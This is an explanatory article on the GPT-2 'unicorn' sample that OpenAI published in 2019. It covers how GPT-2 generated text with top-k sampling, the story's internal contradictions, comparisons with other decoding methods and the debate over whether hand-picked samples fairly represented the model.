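# The GPT-2 unicorn story of 2019: a hand-picked sample and what it led people to believe

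## GPT-2 and the eight samples OpenAI chose to show

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and published eight sample texts to show what it could write. The first was a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A human wrote the first two sentences, and GPT-2 wrote the next nine paragraphs, which include an invented biologist, quotations from him and several contradictions. The story became the most famous piece of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had picked it out of ten attempts, and said so at the time. The conclusions a reader could fairly draw from a sample chosen this way depend on how a language model generates text and on what else OpenAI had decided before publication.

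### The model and its training text

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. This was more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. It was also trained on more than ten times as much text, according to OpenAI's announcement post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The accompanying technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, described four models of the same design, the smallest with 117 million parameters, and used the name GPT-2 only for the largest.

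All four models learned from a collection of web pages called WebText. Earlier researchers had mostly trained on one kind of writing, such as news articles or novels, and Radford and colleagues wanted variety. They also wanted to avoid the many unintelligible pages on the web, but paying people to sort pages by hand would have cost too much. Instead, they followed links posted on Reddit, a discussion site, and kept only those with at least three "karma", the points that come from other users' votes. That left 45 million links, none newer than December 2017. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They took out Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it. The pages they held back for testing include a menswear blog, a guide to the ghosts in Pac-Man and a recipe for mint chocolate cake.

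OpenAI trained GPT-2 on this text to predict the next word. During training, the model takes in a stretch of real writing and assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 further to follow instructions or answer politely. Researchers now call a model without that further training a base model.

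### One token at a time

GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A common word can be a single token, while a rare name may take several. The model starts from a prompt, a piece of text written by a person, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the completion is long enough.

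The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". The product is the likelihood of the text, and training raises it for text like that in WebText.

The program never goes back to revise a word it has drawn. Even a poor one stays in the text that all later tokens have to continue. GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens at once, which is more than the unicorn prompt and story together. Because each draw is random, a second run on the same prompt gives a different text. Each text is called a sample, and OpenAI called the runs "tries".

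Drawing from the full list of 50,257 tokens works badly, and OpenAI did not do it for the unicorn story. It used top-k sampling, which Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, define in three steps: keep the k largest probabilities, divide each by their sum so that they add up to one again, and draw from what is left. Suppose that the text so far is "The unicorns spoke perfect", that only five words could follow, and that k = 2. (The numbers are invented.)

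| Candidate | Model's probability | Probability after top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Latin | 0.10 | 0 |
| French | 0.06 | 0 |
| gravel | 0.04 | 0 |

The two remaining words had a combined probability of 0.80, so "English" rises to 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 and "Spanish" to 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. "Gravel" and "Latin" can no longer appear, even though "Latin" would have been a good word.

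Cutting the list helps because a long text gives the model many chances to pick a nonsensical word. Each such word is very improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they can hold a noticeable share of the probability. If that share were only one in a hundred at each step, a completion of 300 tokens would avoid them all about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). Fan, Lewis and Dauphin gave another reason in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), which Radford and colleagues cite for the method. A model has not seen such mistakes in training, so one unlikely word can damage what comes after it. They set k at 10 for their own stories.

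OpenAI set k to 40 for the unicorn story, so GPT-2 could choose from fewer than one in a thousand of its tokens at each step. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that no fixed k suits every step. A small k excludes good words when hundreds of nouns would fit equally well, which makes the prose bland. When only one or two words make sense, a large k lets in wrong ones, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum then makes those words more probable than they were in the model's original output. Developers still use top-k widely.

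### The announcement and its samples

The post of 14 February made two sorts of claim for GPT-2, one of them based on test scores. Without any training on the tests, GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, it got 63% right, compared with an earlier record of 59% and human scores above 95%. Other results were weak. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset, and Radford and colleagues judged that for practical purposes its performance on tasks it had not trained for was "still far from use-able".

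The samples were the evidence for the other claim, that GPT-2 could continue almost any text at close to human quality and stay coherent for a page or more. Directly after them, OpenAI wrote that they had "substantial policy implications" and listed possible abuses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. A good part of its reasoning for withholding the model therefore also relied on these eight texts.

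OpenAI labeled each opening "System Prompt (human-written)" and each continuation "Model Completion (machine-written)", and noted how many tries the continuation took. Developers today use "system prompt" for standing instructions to a chatbot, but in 2019 OpenAI meant only the text to be continued. The table lists the samples in OpenAI's order.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 wrote | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|
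| Discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | News story with quotations from a biologist | 10 tries |
| Theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati | News report with statements from an energy secretary | first try |
| Shoplifting by the singer Miley Cyrus | Tabloid item, including the line "Scroll down for video" | second try |
| Two paragraphs of OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 | Research announcement with a caption but no figure | first try |
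| Legolas and Gimli's attack on the orcs | Battle scene in the world of *The Lord of the Rings* | first try |
| Homework assignment on the reasons for the US Civil War | Rambling essay with an author's byline | 5 tries |
| Election of John F. Kennedy, back from the dead in a robot body | Acceptance speech, then an article about his brain | 25 tries |
| "Recycling is good for the world", then a furious denial in capitals | Tirade against recycling | 25 tries |

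The labels add up to 70 completions for eight published texts. "First try" and "second try" suggest that someone ran the model until it produced an acceptable completion. "10 tries" could mean the same, with the tenth completion accepted, or it could mean that someone generated ten and chose the best. Radford and colleagues point to the second procedure for the unicorn story, which they reprint in an appendix under the caption "Cherry pick of 10 samples generated with k = 40". It is unclear which procedure was used for the samples with 5 and 25 tries.

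Anyone who wants to check the samples now needs an older copy of the post, because the stored form of OpenAI's current page has only the word "Loading..." where they used to be. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds a capture of OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* from 26 February 2023, with all eight texts and their labels. The capture dates from four years after the announcement, but it agrees with writing from 2019. The technical paper contains the same unicorn story word for word, and Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), a blog post from four days after the announcement, reprints the whole Legolas battle and most of the Civil War essay with the same wording.

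### Prompt, setting, completion

OpenAI chose the prompt, the sampling setting and the completion for the unicorn story, but its labels cover only the choice of completion. People who call the story cherry-picked usually mean that OpenAI picked the completion from ten tries.

The 36-word prompt supplies much of the unicorn story, including the event, the place, the researchers and the style of a popular science report, which a base model then continues. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post who worked in the field made the same point about the Civil War essay, saying that GPT-2 wrote like a pupil because the prompt mentioned homework, and that an opening such as "The causes of the civil war are as follows" would not have produced that style. The unicorn prompt was hard in one respect, because its subject was unlike GPT-2's training text. Radford and colleagues included it to show how the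 model handled such subjects, and they found that samples on them were generally worse. But a reader has no facts about talking unicorns to check the story against. OpenAI did not say how many other prompts it had tried and dropped.

Holtzman and colleagues illustrated the effect of the sampling setting by giving the same unicorn prompt to the second-largest GPT-2 model, about half the size of the full one, under two different settings. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, produced a sentence about a study by Mexican researchers and then repeated the name of their university over and over. Pure sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary, turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge". These texts were selected too, to illustrate two kinds of failure, so neither fairly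 represents its method. But measurements on 5,000 passages also found that text from pure sampling was less predictable than human writing and that the most probable text tended to fall into loops.

OpenAI used different settings for different tasks. Radford and colleagues used k = 2 to summarize news articles, and took the most probable token each time for translation and for questions about a passage. OpenAI also published raw samples from other settings on the page where it shared its code. It posted samples generated with no truncation, with k = 40, and with a "temperature" of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens.

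Top-k sampling changes every text that GPT-2 writes, without anyone reading the result. A user with the model and k set to 40 would have got text of the same general quality as OpenAI did. Picking one completion out of ten, however, changes only what the public sees of the model's output, and it takes a person who reads all ten and can recognize a good one. OpenAI did not say who read the unicorn stories or what they were looking for, and it did not print the nine it passed over. It also chose which of the eight samples to put first, and it could have led with any of the three that were first tries.

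### Nine months without the model

Readers could not run the unicorn prompt through the full GPT-2 themselves, because OpenAI released only the smallest of the four models in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes this decision to fears of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released the two middle sizes in May and August, and the full model on 5 November 2019. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) the same day.

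Raley (2019) observed in *In the wake of Ovid's unicorn*, a talk to scholars of literature and science, that during those nine months the general public could judge the full model only by samples of its writing. She called the unicorn story the most famous of them. In May, OpenAI published a dataset of about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting, but it was for researchers who study machine-written text, and few casual readers are likely to have opened it. When the full model came out, Raley gave it the unicorn prompt herself and after two tries had a text to show her audience. In that text, a team from the University of Edinburgh describes the unicorns as giant sheep, bigger than the average cattle, and gives them a name that is supposed to mean "small unicorns".

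## The unicorn story, its contradictions and how they arose

The completion that OpenAI published contradicts itself, much as Raley's rerun did with its giant "small unicorns". Its contradictions are harder to spot because the surrounding sentences are fluent and the conflicting statements are often some distance apart.

### The story from start to finish

In the prompt's first sentence, "scientist" discovers a herd of unicorns in a remote, unexplored valley in the Andes. In the second, the researchers are even more surprised that the unicorns speak "perfect English". The human who wrote the prompt made the grammatical slip in "scientist", and *Innocent unicorns considered harmful* (Keydana and Luraschi, 2019), a guide to running GPT-2, reprints it with a "sic". GPT-2 kept the singular and continued with "The scientist", although the prompt's second sentence mentions "researchers".

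In GPT-2's first paragraph, the scientist names the population "Ovid's Unicorn", after its "distinctive horn". (Ovid was a Roman poet with no clear connection to the horn.) The animals are silver-white, four-horned and new to science. In the second paragraph, which is a single sentence, the mystery of what sparked this odd phenomenon "is finally solved" after almost two centuries. The main character then appears. Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, was exploring the Andes with several companions when they found a small valley with no other animals or humans. It has a kind of natural fountain between two peaks of rock and "silver snow". The party goes further in, and Pérez describes how blue the water looked from the top of one peak.

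The explorers then see the herd, which is visible from the air but also close enough for them to touch the unicorns' horns. While examining the unicorns, the scientists discover that they speak "some fairly regular English". Pérez adds that they have a common language, "something like a dialect or dialectic". He believes that they may have originated in Argentina, supposedly as descendants of a lost race of people who lived there before humans arrived. Others think that the creatures arose when a human and a unicorn met, in a time before human civilization. Pérez says that such incidents "seem to be quite common" in South America. In the last paragraph, only DNA can show whether the unicorns descend from "a lost alien race". Pérez takes their good English as a sign of evolution, "or at least a change in social organization".

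### What disagrees with what

Some of the faults contradict the prompt, some contradict another part of the story, and some contradict common knowledge. A few contradict two of these.

| In the story | What it conflicts with | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|
| "fairly regular English" | "perfect English" | Prompt |
| A mystery of "almost two centuries" | A new find in an unexplored valley, of animals unknown to science | Prompt and story |
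| Four horns | One "distinctive horn" in the sentence before, and the meaning of "unicorn" | Story and common knowledge |
| The mystery "is finally solved" | The animals' origins are "still unclear" six paragraphs later | Story |
| Animals seen "from the air" | Explorers near enough to touch them | Story |
| "a lost race of people" | "a lost alien race" two paragraphs later | Story |
| People who lived in South America before humans did | People are humans | Common knowledge |
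| A human met a unicorn, and so unicorns came about | There had to be a unicorn already | Common knowledge |

A generous reader can explain away some of these contradictions. The two centuries could refer to old local rumors about the valley, and "from the air" could be a clumsy description of the view from the peak the party had just climbed. "Alien" can mean foreign. The unicorns' English is only slightly worse than in the prompt, and by the last paragraph they speak it "quite well" again. But the reader cannot explain away the horns, or a species that needs one of its own members to begin. A writer who had pictured the animal before describing it would be unlikely to make either mistake.

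One critic on an online forum went through the story line by line at the time and found several of the same faults. The commenter pointed out that a unicorn cannot have four horns and that "from the air" made no sense because the explorers were presumably on foot. The commenter was harshest about the sentence on the two centuries, which sounds like news but doesn't say when the two centuries began, what the phenomenon is or how anyone solved the mystery. The complaint about the phenomenon is slightly unfair, since the prompt had just mentioned English-speaking unicorns, which are an odd phenomenon. The other two complaints hold, because GPT-2 never gave a starting date or a solution. Overall, the commenter found most sentences coherent on their own but thought the document held together only because related subjects and objects kept coming back.

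Much of the story is consistent, though. GPT-2 named Pérez nine times, always with the accent. He remains a scientist throughout, and his companions stay with him. La Paz, Argentina and "those parts of South America" all suit a discovery in the Andes. The text also follows the form of a popular science report. It opens with the find, introduces an expert with his field and university, alternates between narration and quotation, varies its verbs of speaking ("said", "stated", "pointed out") and closes on a quotation about what the find may mean. Another user of the same forum praised this pacing, with a beginning, a middle and an end, which earlier models had lacked.

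### Why the sentences fit and the story does not

The prompt and the story both fit in GPT-2's input, so "distinctive horn" was still there when the model generated "four-horned", and "perfect English" was there until the last line. But at each step GPT-2 only computes probabilities for the next token. The procedure keeps no outline of the story or list of facts about the animals, and it never checks a finished sentence against an earlier one.

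The model may have arrived at "four-horned" through a series of individually plausible choices. The second sentence begins with "These", and a number is a natural next word in a report on newly found animals. "Four" suits animals because so many of them are four-legged, and "horned" fits after "four-" because the previous sentence was about a horn. Each choice agrees with the words near it, but the result is wrong because a unicorn has one horn. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI did not publish the probabilities, though a sampling program that never goes back would have had to keep "four" whatever followed.

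Something similar probably explains why the story has people living in Argentina before humans. The hidden valley whose inhabitants speak a language could come from an article about lost tribes, where the phrase "a lost race of people" would fit. The biologist discussing where a species came from could come from an article about prehistoric animals, and such articles often mention the time before humans arrived. GPT-2 had learned from both kinds of writing, and its sentence begins like an article about lost tribes and ends like one about prehistoric animals.

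The test results in the technical paper fit this picture of good local and weaker overall consistency. In the Children's Book Test, a model has to pick a missing word from ten candidates. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 got 89% right when the missing word was a name, against 92% for people, which partly explains why the story keeps Pérez's name the same throughout. The LAMBADA test is harder because people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess the last word of the passage. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. When the researchers filtered out very common words, which rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose from 53% to the 63% that OpenAI advertised. GPT-2's summaries of news articles had errors even more like the contradiction about the unicorns' horns. It often confused details such as how many cars were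 in a crash, or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. OpenAI's own announcement mentioned stories in which fires burn under water.

Training does push a model towards getting such details right, but only weakly. Take a text of 300 tokens, and suppose that at one place the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 where a better model would give it 0.9. The likelihood of the whole text falls to 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%, of what it could have been. Spread over 300 tokens, that is a loss of only about 0.2% per token. If the model were equally unsure at 100 places, as a model with poor grammar might be, the loss would be about 18% per token. Grammar, spelling and style affect nearly every token, while the number of horns affects one or two. A model trained on the average over all tokens will therefore usually master style long before it can keep count. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic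 applies to any model trained in this way.)

The forum critic instead explained the coherent stretches as phrases one could find in any large collection of text, which GPT-2 merely stitches together. This is hard to rule out for short phrases, but there is evidence against it for longer ones. Radford and colleagues counted how many eight-word sequences in GPT-2's completions also occur in its training data. With k = 40, the setting used for the unicorn story, most completions shared less than 1% of their sequences with the training data, and over 30% shared none. The median for real web articles that the model had not seen was 2.6%, which suggests that people who write for the web reuse longer phrases more often than GPT-2 did.

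The critic's further claim, that a model which learns only the likelihood of word sequences cannot learn what follows from what, is too strong. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous reference that a reader can resolve only with some common sense. GPT-2 got 71% of them right with no training for the task, against 92% or more for people. The test is small, with only 273 examples. Still, prediction had taught GPT-2 something about how the world works, though not reliably enough to avoid contradictions such as a unicorn with more than one horn.

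### Would another way of choosing words have helped?

A program outside the model picks each token, so a better program might seem like a way to prevent the contradictions. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had not yet explored methods more advanced than top-k sampling, such as beam search.

Fast Forward Labs' *Open-ended Text Generation* (2019) explains beam search by starting with greedy search, a simpler method that takes the most probable word at every step. Greedy search can miss the most probable text. Suppose a sentence can start with "A", which has a probability of 0.6, or "B", which has 0.4, and the best next word has a probability of 0.3 after "A" but 0.9 after "B". Greedy search takes "A" and ends up with a text whose probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search with a width of two keeps both openings, extends each of them, and ranks the text starting with "B" first because its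 probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. With a width of ten, it keeps the ten most probable partial texts at every step. This works well in translation, where the original sentence largely determines what the output should be.

Beam search failed badly on the unicorn prompt. The text that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university came from the second-largest GPT-2 model, which has 762 million parameters. In the first version of their paper, Holtzman and colleagues had used the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, and a beam width of ten. After a garbled sentence or two about unicorns and a professor, that text repeated the words "of the world to be a" until the end.

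A better search would not have prevented the loops, because the model gives them a very high probability. Holtzman and colleagues fed the original GPT model the sentence "I don't know" again and again, and the probability of "know" rose with every repetition until it came close to one. They found the same with every string they tried. Human writing is often fairly predictable for a moment and then becomes surprising, because people tend not to state the obvious. Searching for the most probable text therefore produces text that people rarely write. The model's tendency to repeat earlier words probably also helps keep a name like Pérez the same through a whole story.

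Pure sampling avoids the loops but can produce incoherent text, such as the cattle that say "Lunch, marge". Holtzman and colleagues blame what they call the unreliable tail, the many improbable tokens that top-k sampling is meant to cut off. The model has learned these small probabilities less well than the large ones. To estimate the tail's total probability, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the words that GPT ranked below the one a human author had used, which came to 31% on average. At that rate, a draw from the tail is likely within three words and almost certain within twenty. The estimate is high, since a word ranked just below the author's choice may also be good. But one bad word can be enough to make the text after it incoherent, because language models rely too much on the most recent words.

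OpenAI's story was sampled with k = 40, so every token in it, including those in "four-horned" and "alien", was among the forty that GPT-2 ranked highest at that point. None of the story's contradictions therefore came from the far end of the low-probability tail.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to cut off the tail of improbable tokens. It fixes a share of probability, p, instead of a number of tokens. The program goes down the list from the most probable token, stops as soon as the running total reaches p, and draws from the tokens it has collected. It therefore keeps more tokens when many are plausible and fewer when one or two are much more likely than the rest. Take the sentence "The unicorns spoke perfect" again, with English at 0.50, Spanish at 0.30, Latin at 0.10, French at 0.06 and "gravel" at 0.04. With p = 0.9 the program keeps English, Spanish and Latin, whereas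 top-k with k = 2 removed Latin. If English had stood at 0.95, the program would have kept only English.

To compare the methods, they measured perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = (1 / p(s₁, …, sₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.01, about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. When a model predicts human text, lower perplexity is better. Generated text should instead match the perplexity of human writing, so its perplexity can be too low as well as too high.

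Their second measure, HUSE, uses human readers. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then labelled each text as generated or human-written, using only the ratings and the probability that the language model gave the text. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it does no better than guessing.

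| Text | Perplexity | HUSE | Share of texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | – | 0.28% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | – | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.67 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.19 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.94 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.97 | 0.36% |

Pure sampling gave text almost twice as surprising as human writing, while OpenAI's setting, top-k with k = 40, gave text little more than half as surprising. Nucleus sampling came closest to human writing on both measures. Top-k with k = 640 was not far behind, so the short list of candidate words causes much of the trouble at k = 40. However, the researchers warn that top-k text becomes less coherent when k is as large as 640.

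The low HUSE score of 0.19 for the method behind the unicorn story, top-k sampling, needs careful interpretation. Top-k sampling gives any token outside the top k a probability of zero. A long human text will almost always contain such a token, so the whole text also has a probability of zero, and the classifier can recognize it from that alone. In early trials, both top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to 0 for this reason, even though people liked the texts. Holtzman and colleagues avoided the problem by mixing in the full distribution, with a weight of one tenth, when they generated texts for this test. The raters therefore read text that was slightly more random than true top-k output. The low score also partly reflects how predictable the wording was, which a reader of one good story may not mind.

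Neither measure specifically detects contradictions. A single unlikely "four" in 300 tokens hardly changes the perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that such statistics cannot properly measure coherence, and the text they use to showcase nucleus sampling itself seems to mix up whales and birds.

### The same prompt on the full model

The unicorn prompt became a standard example for researchers who invent new ways of choosing tokens, so quite a few other completions can now be compared with OpenAI's. Zhu, Hao and Wang printed six from the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in *Penalty Decoding* (2023), one for each method they compared. Typical sampling and η-sampling are two more ways to shorten the list of candidate tokens. Contrastive search considers a few likely tokens and favors those least similar to the text so far. Penalty decoding, their own method, picks the most probable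 token after lowering the scores of recently used ones.

| Method | What GPT-2 wrote | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | A student of "Andean clouded leopards" finds that the unicorns "had a language of their own" | The prompt has them speak English, and clouded leopards live in Asia |
| Nucleus | The unicorns belong to the same genus as the "Asian hornless horse" | There is no such horse |
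| Typical | People have reported about 1,200 unicorn sightings since the 1860s | The discovery is no longer shocking |
| η-sampling | The unicorns are the "Andean llama herd", a wild species of goat | Llamas are not goats |
| Contrastive | This may be the largest herd of unicorns in the world | Other herds must already be known |
| Penalty | An indigenous group made the discovery, and the "unicorn language" may help humans talk to animals | In the prompt, scientists made it, and the unicorns can already talk to humans |

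None of the six mentions English, but at 128 tokens or fewer they are too short for this to show that OpenAI's story kept to its subject better. OpenAI's story does not mention English until its sixth paragraph either. It is fairer to look at the language that some of the six give the unicorns instead. OpenAI's story is also inconsistent here, since Pérez says that the animals have a common language like a dialect, and then the story returns to English at the end.

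Zhu and colleagues printed the six completions to showcase their own method, whose text they judged coherent and logical, and highlighted the words relevant to the prompt. But relevance is easier to achieve than agreement with the prompt, since a text can mention unicorns, language and South America in every line and still get the prompt's facts wrong. Their automatic measure of coherence has a similar weakness. It is the average log-probability that another language model assigns to the completion given its prompt, and values nearer zero count as better. Beam search scored −0.68, ahead of top-k at −1.74 and nucleus sampling at −2.13, although its texts were the most repetitive.

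Two human judges, both English-language experts, compared completions of 50 prompts and preferred penalty decoding to top-k in 66% of cases and to nucleus sampling in 76%. Nucleus sampling had scored best on HUSE, but here it did worse than top-k against penalty decoding. The top-k setting was much narrower than OpenAI's, with k below 10, and Zhu and colleagues warn that 50 prompts are few. When they used a later OpenAI language model as the judge, top-k beat penalty decoding by 56% to 44%.

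### The same prompt on smaller models

Reruns on the smaller models have the same faults, often in a cruder form. The 2022 tutorial *Generating Human-level Text with Contrastive Search in Transformers*, from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, has three long completions from the second-largest model. OpenAI's paper lists that model at 762 million parameters. Programmers now usually give the sizes of the three smaller models as 124, 355 and 774 million, slightly more than the paper's figures.

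The text from greedy search begins well, with a Dr. David R. Williams of the University of California, Santa Cruz, surprised that the unicorns can communicate in English. His team then traces the unicorns' ancestry to the Incas, whom the story places in the region two thousand years ago, although the Inca empire dates from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The text repeats the team's conclusion and a quotation about the Incas until the program stops. As in OpenAI's story, the unicorns have human ancestors, even though this text came from a smaller model and a method with no randomness. Evidently an Andean setting and a spoken language were enough to make a lost people one of the likelier continuations.

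With nucleus sampling, this model avoided the loop but drifted off topic. Its story places the study in the *Journal of Zoology* and has an Oxford professor mention sightings in Siberia and the Gobi Desert. By the third paragraph it is about tiny animals with shiny coats, and by the fourth it is about moths and a pair called "Isis and Charon", who taught their young to call out. In the comparison by Holtzman and colleagues, nucleus sampling produced text with the statistics closest to human writing, but it could still produce a story far less coherent than the one OpenAI picked.

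The contrastive search completion is the best of the three and fails in much the same way as OpenAI's story. It includes a BBC report, a scientist from Bristol and GPS collars, and long stretches of it make sense. But the prompt calls the valley unexplored, while in the story it is a center of poaching and local villagers have a wealth of information about the herd. The scientist knew that the area was "rich in rhino horn", although there are no rhinos in the Andes. From the GPS data, his team counts three or more species in a herd that seems to have one male and two females. One of these females is the male's mother, and "the other two" are her daughters, which makes three females. Hugging Face presented contrastive search as a way to get human-level text from existing models, and the individual sentences in this example come fairly close.

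The smallest model could also keep up the style for a while. In September 2019, a programmer posted one of its completions in *An unmodified sample from 117M* (leogao2, 2019). The programmer used a beam width of eight, k = 2 and a penalty on repeated words. The completion opens like a press release, with a journal, a university and a list of funders that includes the US Department of Agriculture and the British health department. The dates then contradict each other. The unicorns have lived in the valley for more than 100 years, and also for thousands of years. In the story, humans brought them to North America around 1900, during the Great Depression in the United Kingdom, which actually began some three decades later. They came from "other parts of North America, such as the Andes Mountains". A co-author celebrates the first unicorns found in the wild, but in the next paragraph they are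 domesticated, and at no point do they speak.

After a closing quotation, the text switches abruptly to deaths from alcohol in the United States. The model had finished the unicorn article and started another, which can look like an extreme case of losing its subject. GPT-2's training data put a special marker between one web page and the next, and here the model produced that marker itself. The program did not stop at the marker, so the model went on to generate a new article. The same thing happened in one of the completions that Radford and colleagues printed from the smallest model, where the life of a Civil War soldier ends and a news report from Moscow begins.

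## The case that the samples were a fair demonstration

Defenders of the samples can accept that the unicorn story contradicts itself, because OpenAI never called it typical or free of mistakes. They argue that OpenAI described its choices openly, and that a sample is meant to show what a model can do, so one good text is enough.

### What OpenAI told its readers

OpenAI printed the number of tries with each sample and introduced the texts as "select samples". In a footnote, it said that it had chosen the samples by hand and was "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", but believed them to be "not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". "Meta" probably means that OpenAI selected twice, first picking a completion for each prompt and then picking which prompts to show.

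Just below the samples, OpenAI listed the model's weaknesses, including repetitive text, unnatural changes of topic and descriptions of fires under water. It also said that a good sample usually took "a few tries", with the number depending on how familiar the model was with the subject, and that GPT-2 could do badly on technical or esoteric material.

In the appendix to the technical paper, Radford and colleagues printed the unicorn story along with eleven GPT-2 completions that they had not cherry-picked, six of them for a single mint chocolate cake recipe. Readers of the paper could therefore compare the chosen story with ordinary output.

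The labels in the post also give some indication of GPT-2's ordinary output, since they show that three of the eight samples were first tries. If GPT-2 had written an acceptable text only one time in ten, the chance of three or more first-try successes in eight prompts would have been about 4%. But this calculation assumes that OpenAI chose the eight prompts before seeing any results. If it tried fifty prompts and kept the ones that went well, three first tries would be no surprise. OpenAI disclosed clearly how it selected completions, but in the footnote it acknowledged selecting prompts in this way without saying how many it had tried.

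### A story with no original to copy

Radford and colleagues mention the unicorns only once in the body of their paper, in the last lines of a section called "Generalization vs Memorization". The section addresses the worry that GPT-2 did well on tests because it had seen the answers in training. They don't explain why they mention the unicorns there, but the placement suggests they saw the story as evidence that GPT-2 could do more than recite its training data. The web can't have held many news reports about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, so a model that could only recite articles would have had nothing to draw on.

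GPT-2 could recite passages from its training data. Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address appears about 40 times in WebText. When Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first sentence and a half and always took the most probable token, it reproduced the speech. With random sampling, it copied the speech at first but typically drifted from it within 100 to 200 tokens.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, also examined how much memorization had helped the model's test scores. It counted the eight-word sequences that the tests shared with WebText, GPT-2's training data, as it had for the model's completions. On average, the test sets of common language-modelling datasets shared 3.2% of their sequences with WebText, less than the 5.9% they shared with their own training sets. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from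 63.2% to 62.9%.

If the story was meant to show that GPT-2 doesn't just copy, choosing it from ten completions does little to weaken it as evidence. The choice could mislead readers only if the best completion stood out because GPT-2 had copied it from human writing. That is unlikely, because the story contradicts itself and GPT-2's completions overlap little with WebText.

This defence has two weaknesses. The story appears in the appendix under "Robustness", as an example of an unfamiliar subject, and not with the tests for memorization. OpenAI also mentioned neither purpose in the announcement post, where most people came across the story. It presented the samples there as examples of text of "unprecedented quality".

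### What one good text proves

OpenAI's main claim about the samples was that GPT-2 "is capable of" writing them. A high jumper who clears two metres once in ten attempts can jump two metres, despite the nine failures. Likewise, one good story proves that GPT-2 can write one, if nobody edited it.

The argument for judging GPT-2 by hand-picked samples matters most for misuse, because a person who wants to spread a false story can generate several drafts and discard the bad ones. The best of ten completions is therefore a fairer guide to the danger than the average one. If each completion independently has probability p of being good, the chance of at least one good completion in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1, that is 65% for ten tries and 88% for twenty.

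OpenAI reasoned in much this way when it decided to release the second-smallest model in May 2019. The factors it listed included "the role of humans in the text generation process" and how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model. Coherent text was harder to get from the new model than from the full one, and OpenAI judged its risk of misuse to be substantially lower. By this reasoning, the number of tries needed to get a good sample is part of the risk, because more tries mean more work for the person using the model.

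In March 2023, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, wrote of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 that nobody knew the full extent of what the model could do at release, and so nobody knew all its possible misuses either. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted the remark in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*. If Clark is right, a model's average output on the day of release is a poor guide to what determined users will eventually get from it.

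Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex also read the samples as evidence of ability. He called the big picture of the Legolas battle "beautiful" and its details "a mess". The prompt named only Legolas, Gimli and some orcs, but GPT-2 appropriately added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and had the heroes win and make speeches. Characters also vanished, and the text was inconsistent about whether there was one Ring or two. Alexander compared the result to a dream, but concluded that GPT-2 had picked up a rudimentary understanding of the world in learning language. He left out the labels giving the number of tries. This made no difference for the battle, which was a first try, but the Civil War essay he also quoted had taken five.

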